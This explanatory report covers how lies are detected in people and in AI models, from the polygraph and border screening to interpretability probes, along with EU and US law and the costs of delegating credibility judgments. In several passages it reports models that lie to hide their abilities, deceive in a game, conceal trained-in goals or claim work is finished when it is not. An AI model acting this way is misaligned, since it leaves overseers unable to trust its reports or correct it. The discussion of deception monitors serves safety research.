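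Researchers using this method don't have to decide in advance what they are looking for, as they do when they train a probe on labelled lies. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the description to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their main findings with other methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but that they are not reliable enough to be its main defence.

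### Comparison with human lies

Researchers who study human lies rarely have fully verifiable statements to work with, but they can usually assume that people know whether they stole a wallet or cheated in a game. Researchers who study AI can easily check whether a model's answer to a trivia question is correct, but it is much harder for them to establish that the model believed something else. They do have the advantage of being able to fit a detector to a single speaker. AISI trained its probes and its unrelated-questions classifier separately for every model, whereas a detector for human lies is usually used on strangers.

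Research on human lies and research on AI lies both rely heavily on staged lies. A model instructed to give a wrong answer resembles a participant paid to invent a hotel review, because in both cases the reason to lie comes mostly from the researchers. Research on human lies has no clear equivalent of a model trained to hide a belief. Lies that arise without an instruction, as in Four Bridges, are closer to everyday deception, but researchers still designed the game so that keeping a secret could be an advantage.

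AI systems may also lack anything like a dishonest character. The forum post *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* observes that current models exaggerate their work and claim to have finished before they have, seem embarrassed when this is pointed out, and then do it again. It also reports that training mid-sized models on their own false but plausible reasoning usually had almost the same later effects as training them on true reasoning. If that holds more widely, a model's lie about one thing may be only weak evidence that it will lie about another.

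Base rates are even less certain for AI than for people. In the tests by Hopkins and colleagues, every model lied more than 76% of the time when it had a reason to hide its abilities, but less than about 32% of the time in tests of sycophancy. Small changes to a setting can matter as much as the choice of model. When Casey and colleagues told all the players in Four Bridges that one of them knew where the death room was, six of the eight models deceived far less often. None of these rates measures how often a model lies in ordinary use, so nobody can yet calculate what share of a detector's alarms would be right outside these tests.

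## Whether to delegate credibility judgments: cases, law and arguments

The US government and the European Union have both funded methods meant to detect lies. In the best-known cases, officials used the method, or planned to, before anyone had shown that it worked.

### Airports, borders and the Pentagon

In 2007, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) launched Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), which trained staff to pick out possible terrorists using 94 criteria. Some concerned microexpressions, facial expressions that last a fraction of a second and, according to the psychologist Paul Ekman, expose a person's true emotions. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* puts the cost at $900 million between 2007 and 2013. It reports that the programme led to racial profiling and that the TSA deployed it without scientific validation. In 2013,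 Congress's auditors recommended limiting its funding, but the TSA kept it going under a new name. People made the judgments in SPOT, but software that reads microexpressions would depend on the same unproven link between faces and lies.

Between 2016 and 2019, the EU funded a more automated approach called iBorderCtrl, one of the AI lie detectors covered in MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020). Travellers sat at a webcam and answered questions from an animated border guard, while software scored small movements of their faces for signs of deception. The developers had tested an early version on about 30 people, some answering honestly and others acting out a lie, and reported accuracy of about 75%. With so few people, the margin of error is around 15 percentage points, and a volunteer acting out a lie has much less at stake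 than a smuggler. The project held trials with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia, but the system never went into regular use.

Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued to see the project's documents. In 2021 the EU's General Court gave him access to some of them but let others stay secret to protect commercial interests, and he lost his appeal in 2023. Outsiders therefore still can't fully check the publicly funded test.

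The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people for access to secrets, has studied whether eye movements reveal lies. It used EyeDetect, a commercial product that records a person's pupils and eye movements during on-screen questions and calculates a "credibility score". According to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization*, tests at the Defense Intelligence Agency had given mixed results by 2022. The Pentagon then commissioned a national laboratory to build a decision algorithm that the government would own, Congress added $3 million, and field trials followed. The 2026 budget lists no new money for the project. The Intercept (2023) quotes a member of the EyeDetect maker's advisory board who said in 2020 that he didn't use the product because its data were limited and came mostly from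 one laboratory.

DCSA now wants $30.3 million over five years for a programme called Polygraph Next, which Congress has not yet approved. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*, reports that the plan includes AI scoring and "standoff sensing", or taking readings from a person's body without attaching a device. In 2023, the Pentagon chose two companies to build prototypes. One says it can measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, and the other tracks head movement, facial skin temperature and pore activity.

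The Pentagon had reasons to doubt these methods before it chose them. JASON, a group of scientific advisers to the government, had reviewed several of them, including thermal imaging and eye tracking, and found most unproven and none mature (Federation of American Scientists, 2021). It also concluded that the ordinary polygraph can distinguish lies from truths at rates well above chance when the questions concern a specific incident, but is not useful for screening, which is the purpose of Polygraph Next.

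The prototypes may also pass the Pentagon's tests without detecting lies. A solicitation quoted by DefenseScoop called for sensors "validated against current CA [credibility assessment] measures". A camera could meet that standard by reading a pulse as accurately as a polygraph does, which wouldn't show that a pulse reveals lying.

Pentagon researchers were also working on AI that would estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces, according to slides described in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026). When Sternstein asked about criticism of this work, DCSA replied on 30 September that its current polygraph research does not include generative AI, large language models, microexpressions or voice analysis. It said it would keep monitoring such technologies, but did not address the slides' other models, which were meant to find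 "deceptive speech" patterns.

In October 2026, the Pentagon had ruled out some kinds of AI for the time being but had not given up on AI scoring. Neither Stanciuc nor Sternstein reports that an AI verdict has decided anyone's clearance. The polygraph remains in heavy use, and about 50 officers on the Joint Staff recently took one during a search for the source of leaks.

### European law

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of lie detectors and classes others as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must test their accuracy, document how they work and design them so that a person can oversee them.

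| Use of AI | Treatment under the AI Act | Date |
|---|---|---|
| An employer or school infers emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Police or border officers use AI as a polygraph "or similar tool" | High-risk | From 2 December 2027 |
| Police or prosecutors use AI to evaluate how reliable evidence is | High-risk | From 2 December 2027 |
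| A company infers customers' emotions from their voices | High-risk | From 2 December 2027 |

Annex III of the Act, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), lists the high-risk uses. It covers polygraph-like tools only "in so far as their use is permitted" by other EU or national law, so a country can still forbid its police to use them. The preamble, as printed by artificialintelligenceact.eu, takes the same approach to migration, asylum and border control. The European Commission gives the example of a system, similar to iBorderCtrl, that analyses a traveller's verbal and non-verbal behaviour during an interview with a border guard. The Commission's guidance on policing, *Law Enforcement*, gives the imbalance of power between the authorities and the person they are judging as the reason for strict rules.

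These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force that bought a lie detector in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties applied. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a European equivalent of the Pentagon's programme.

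It is less clear how the workplace ban applies to lie detection. The ban mentions only emotions, but the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system also covers intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* argues that this makes it uncertain whether the ban covers intentions. This matters because lying depends on an intention to mislead, and a liar may feel no particular emotion. The law firm Freshfields points out that the European Commission, in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), interprets the ban as covering intentions too. If courts agree, an employer cannot use AI to judge from applicants' faces whether they intend to deceive.

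The employer might still be able to analyse their words. Another law firm, CMS, says the ban does not cover systems that infer emotions from written text without biometric data. A text classifier that scores a job application for honesty would probably count as high-risk under the Act's rules on recruitment, but it would not be illegal.

### American law

The United States restricts the use of lie detectors by private employers more than by the government. Under the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, most private employers may not require or ask staff and applicants to take a lie detector test. The law covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and any "similar device" used to give an opinion about a person's honesty. WIRED's *An Eye Scanning Lie Detector Is Forging a Dystopian Future* discusses this limit in connection with EyeDetect. Congress wrote the definition long before AI could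 analyse text, and it isn't obvious whether software that scores a written statement is a device.

The law lets an employer investigating a theft request a polygraph test under strict conditions, but the employer can't dismiss someone because of the result without additional supporting evidence. The law doesn't apply to federal, state or local governments, so it doesn't prevent the Pentagon from testing its staff.

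Courts usually exclude polygraph results, as the Associated Press' *Pentagon is the latest agency to announce a leak investigation* notes. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that bars them from military trials. The defendant wanted to use a test he had passed, so the rule kept out evidence of innocence as well as guilt. The Court cited the lack of agreement about the polygraph's reliability. Four justices added that deciding who is lying is the jury's job, and that jurors might give a machine's answer too much weight.

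Exceptions can do serious harm. Emmanuel Mervilus, whose story opens the investigation by MIT Technology Review, took a polygraph test to prove he had not committed a robbery in New Jersey. He agreed in advance that the court could hear the result. The examiner reported that he had lied, and a jury convicted him. An appeals court overturned the conviction, and a second jury acquitted him without hearing about the polygraph.

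Biometric Update found that, as of 2025, no directive from the Director of National Intelligence explicitly authorised agencies to use eye movements or algorithmic deception scores as evidence in security clearance decisions. No directive clearly forbids it either.

### The case for delegation

Machines often judge credibility better than people who have only a statement to go on. Loconte and colleagues argue this for text classifiers, based on their pooled accuracy of 74.4%, compared with about 54% for people. The comparison matters most when someone has to judge a story without other evidence, as an asylum officer may have to do with an account of an attack that left no documents.

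But asylum is also a setting where a machine's accuracy is hard to measure, because researchers would need to know which claims are true. Classifiers trained on one subject also often fail on others. In many other settings, officials can look for evidence instead of trusting a machine or a hunch. People are right much more than 54% of the time when they can question a speaker about facts and check the answers.

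Some critics of the polygraph, including an interviewee in Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs and what a recent failure means* (2026), expect AI to replace it with something better. The interviewee objects that the polygraph measures physiology, not truth. AI that scores heart rates from a camera would have the same limitation, because better scoring can extract more information from a signal but can't add information the signal doesn't contain.

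A second argument is that machines are fast, cheap and consistent. Mark Nehmer, DCSA's analytics chief, says AI can cut parts of the vetting process from "months to hours", according to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026). Biometric Update reports that the agency's automated checks already reveal potentially damaging information about people with a secret clearance seven years and one month earlier than the old periodic reviews did. However, these checks search criminal and other records. An analyst can verify an arrest record, and an employee can dispute it, so the checks' success is no evidence that a program can tell when an employee is lying.

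Consistency is valuable only if the verdicts are good, and not every AI is consistent. A fixed classifier always gives the same text the same score, but Full Fact found that chatbots could answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next. Low cost also has a disadvantage, because it removes a limit on how many people an agency tests. If 5% of honest people fail a test, an agency that can afford 10,000 sessions a year will wrongly fail up to 500 people. If a camera lets it screen a million, it could wrongly fail up to 50,000.

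A more distinctive advantage of machines is that outsiders can measure their errors. Researchers can have a model judge the same person a thousand times, which they can't do with an official, and can change the speaker's name or dialect to see whether the verdict changes. An official's hunch usually leaves no record. A DCSA spokesperson told Biometric Update that the agency evaluates new technologies with "rigorous, scientific practices".

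Measuring a system's accuracy still requires knowing who lied. An agency that doesn't know which employees lied may instead score a new system by how often it agrees with polygraph examiners. Suppose the examiners are right 75% of the time and the system agrees with them 90% of the time. The system's own accuracy could be anywhere from 65%, if it is wrong whenever they disagree, to 85%, if it is right whenever they disagree. The agency couldn't tell from the high agreement rate whether the system was an improvement. Being able to measure errors is therefore a strong reason to test machines, but it justifies using one only after somebody has tested it on cases like those it will judge.

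### The case against

When lies are rare, most accusations are false. The National Research Council based its case against polygraph screening mainly on this point, and JASON's distinction between screening and specific incidents supports the same point. Markowitz and Levine found that their model did worst when the share of lies was realistic, and they advise against using certain language models for lie detection at present.

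Defenders of screening can reply that an agency can treat a flag as a reason to test someone again rather than as an accusation. If a test is 75% accurate on both lies and truths, and 4% of the people tested are lying, only 11% of those flagged are liars. If a second test were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, 27% of the people who failed both would be liars. After a third such test, the figure would be 53%, but more than half of the liars would have been cleared by passing one of the tests.

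The reply works only if the tests make different mistakes. An honest person who is nervous at the first session will probably be nervous at the second, and a classifier that errs because of someone's writing style will make the same error again. The follow-up therefore has to use another kind of evidence, such as travel records or a witness. The investigator then does most of the work of establishing the truth.

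Another objection is that the accused can't contest a verdict that comes without reasons. The AI Act's preamble warns that a lack of transparency and documentation in AI used for policing can hamper a person's defence. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them.

One could reply that people's reasons are not much better. People are poor at describing how they detect lies, while a model can at least list the features that raised its score. We also don't always demand reasons from a machine before we act on its result. A driver who fails a breath test can ask for a blood test without understanding how the breathalyser works. But there is no comparable test for lying. In 1982, polygraph tests meant to find the source of a leak led to a false accusation against John Tillson, a Pentagon manager. He cleared his name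 only because the reporter who had received the leak assured the defense secretary that Tillson was not the source. Few people accused of lying have such a witness. A list of the features that raised their score wouldn't help them much either, since an honest person can't prove that they had an innocent reason for giving few details.

Many copies of one model also make the same mistakes. Sternstein interviewed critics, including national security lawyers, scientists and AI auditors, who warn that AI would compound errors in vetting. If five independent interviewers each wrongly disbelieve 30% of honest applicants, the chance that all five disbelieve a given honest applicant is about 0.2%. If five employers use the same model on the same application, that chance can be 30%. A trick that fools one copy of a model will also fool the others. Sophie van der Zee, who studies deception at Erasmus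 University in Rotterdam, says in *Media Monitor* (2026) that "if you know how it works, you can beat it".

Human interviewers' judgments are not independent, though, because some honest people strike almost everybody as dishonest. The true chance of failing with all five is therefore higher than 0.2%. A developer that finds a mistake in a model can also correct every copy at once, whereas retraining thousands of officers has little effect. This advantage matters only if somebody is looking for mistakes and has the power to make the developer fix them.

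Finally, whoever controls the model can bias its results, perhaps without changing the software. An agency under pressure to find a leaker could quietly lower the threshold for suspicion and flag many more loyal employees. Marion Oswald, a law professor, connects the Pentagon's interest in lie detection to the administration's concern about leaks and loyalty, according to *Media Monitor*. She also fears that new detectors will serve more as a psychological prop than a scientific tool. A detector used to frighten people into confessing does not have to be accurate, so its owner has little reason to measure its errors. JASON's report made this point sarcastically, saying a foil-covered cardboard box would do the job of voice stress analysis for less money.

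Institutions run by people can be biased too, and secrecy makes bias hard to find in either case. Openness helps because outsiders can check published rules, as Wack and Warren did with X's scoring code. Full Fact argues that chatbots should be assessed independently, not by the companies that make them. It cites the head of Microsoft AI, who told the BBC that outside auditors should have access to companies' systems. Independent audits suit public chatbots, which anyone can question, but they are harder to arrange for a classified vetting system, where the agency may treat the algorithm, the threshold and the results as secret.

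### Relying on an instrument and trusting a judge

Some of this disagreement comes from using the word "trust" both for reliance and for trust in a fuller sense, which can be betrayed. The philosopher Annette Baier illustrated the difference with Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walks. If Kant had slept in one day, his neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never undertaken to tell them the time.

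In the same way, people who rely on a thermometer need to know how accurate it is and when it fails, and they remain responsible for what they do with the reading. A court judge, by contrast, hears the accused, gives reasons that a higher court can review, and can face censure for carelessness or bias. People who lose a case may still accept the result because someone considered their side and answers for the decision.

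An AI's credibility verdict looks like a judgment, often with reasons attached, but the system that produced it can't be held accountable for it. Nor is the system a dependable instrument unless somebody knows its error rate in the setting where people use it. If the software flags a traveller as deceptive, the officer may cite the software and shift the blame to the agency, which may in turn blame the developer, so nobody has to defend a decision they all took part in.

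People can doubt that the polygraph can judge credibility and still accept it as an investigative tool. The psychologist David Lykken, one of its best-known critics, argued that it records the body's responses and that no set of responses is unique to lying. Yet according to the Federation of American Scientists, he did not object in principle to police using it in investigations. For example, it might show that a suspect reacts to a detail of the crime that only the culprit would know. That would give the police a lead, but they would still have to find evidence that could persuade a court.

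The same distinction suggests that when an agency uses AI, people need to be able to trust the agency but don't have to trust the model. To deserve that trust, the agency needs to publish the error rate, hear appeals, repair the damage when it is wrong, and name an official who is responsible for each decision. Any human reviewer it adds needs independent evidence and the authority to overrule the machine.

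### Four uses compared by the cost of error

How sure a detector must be depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. Acting on a verdict that someone is lying makes sense if the probability that it is right exceeds this value:

required probability = cost of acting on a wrong verdict ÷ (cost of acting on a wrong verdict + cost of missing a lie)

The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If we take the ratio literally, conviction requires a probability of guilt of 10 ÷ 11, or 91%. If acting on a wrong verdict does a twentieth as much harm as missing a lie, the required probability that the person is lying is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. A detector that is good enough for one use can therefore be far too weak for another.

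| Use | Harm if it wrongly says "lie" or "false" | Harm if it wrongly says "honest" or "true" | How people can find the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusing a suspect | An innocent person loses a job or their liberty | A guilty person escapes | Outside evidence, if there is any |
| Adding context to a post | Readers doubt something true | Readers believe something false | Open the cited sources |
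| Ranking items for review | A reviewer wastes time and an honest person waits | A problem goes unseen | Check a random sample of low-ranked items |
| Clearing an AI as honest | The developer investigates an honest system | A deceptive system goes into use | Other tests, or the harm it does |

**Accusing a suspect.** No detector described so far comes near 91% in realistic conditions. Even in a group where half the suspects are guilty, a failed test on the National Research Council's weaker polygraph meant an 81% chance that the suspect was lying. Language models also tend to disbelieve people who deny wrongdoing. An AI could still help investigators by comparing a suspect's account with phone records and listing the contradictions. Unlike a verdict of "deceptive", a contradiction gives the suspect something specific to answer, for instance by explaining that someone else had the phone.

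**Adding context to a post** is a much better candidate for delegation. The AI judges a claim rather than a person's honesty, and readers can open the sources it cites. If wrongly casting doubt on a true post is about as bad as leaving a false one alone, a note only has to be more likely right than wrong, though a platform that wants people to keep believing its notes should aim higher. On X, human raters have to approve a Community Note before everyone sees it, whereas Grok's replies appear without any check. The serious objections to this use are those about repeated errors and control, because one company's program writes about half of the notes that X displays. Independent testing and published rules would reduce both risks. So would letting the AI say that it doesn't know, especially about new images from a war. A confident note without sources would encourage "epistemia", the illusion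 of having verified something.

**Ranking items for human review.** In Defense One, Nehmer describes this use at DCSA, where AI makes "little tiny decisions" and then passes them to a person. An unnecessary review does less harm than a missed problem, so flags that are right 11% of the time can be worth following up when the required probability is only 5%. But reviewers never see the items the machine ranks low, so its misses stay hidden unless somebody checks those items too. If a detector misses 10 of the 40 lies in a group of 1,000 statements and clears 730 statements in all, a random check of 73 cleared statements would be expected to find one lie. Repeated checks would let the agency estimate how many lies the detector misses.

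Ranking can also harm people. SPOT officially only selected passengers for more screening, yet this still led to racial profiling. Officials may also give scores more weight over time. If an eye-movement score enters a database alongside arrests and debts, as Biometric Update expects, an official may later treat it as a finding about the person's character. To prevent this, an agency could delete the score after the review and forbid citing it as a reason for a decision.

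**Clearing an AI system as honest.** The more dangerous mistake here is trusting a liar, the opposite of a criminal case. Investigating an honest model takes time and money, but wrongly clearing a deceptive one exposes everyone who uses it. A detector whose alarms are useful can still be almost worthless for clearing a model. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding a goal, and the model denies it when asked. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, one probe's scores imply that it would flag about 5% of the lies from models trained to conceal something and 1% of honest answers. If the probe doesn't flag the denial, the chance of a hidden goal falls only from 10% to 9.6%.

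More questions would help if the probe's misses were random, but a probe that can't detect a particular kind of lie will miss it every time. The developer also has a commercial interest in a clean result, so the argument for outside auditors is especially strong here. Developers can reasonably delegate the search for suspicious answers to a detector, because a false alarm leads to little more than an unnecessary investigation. On present evidence, they can't delegate the decision that a model is honest, and someone has to be accountable for releasing it.
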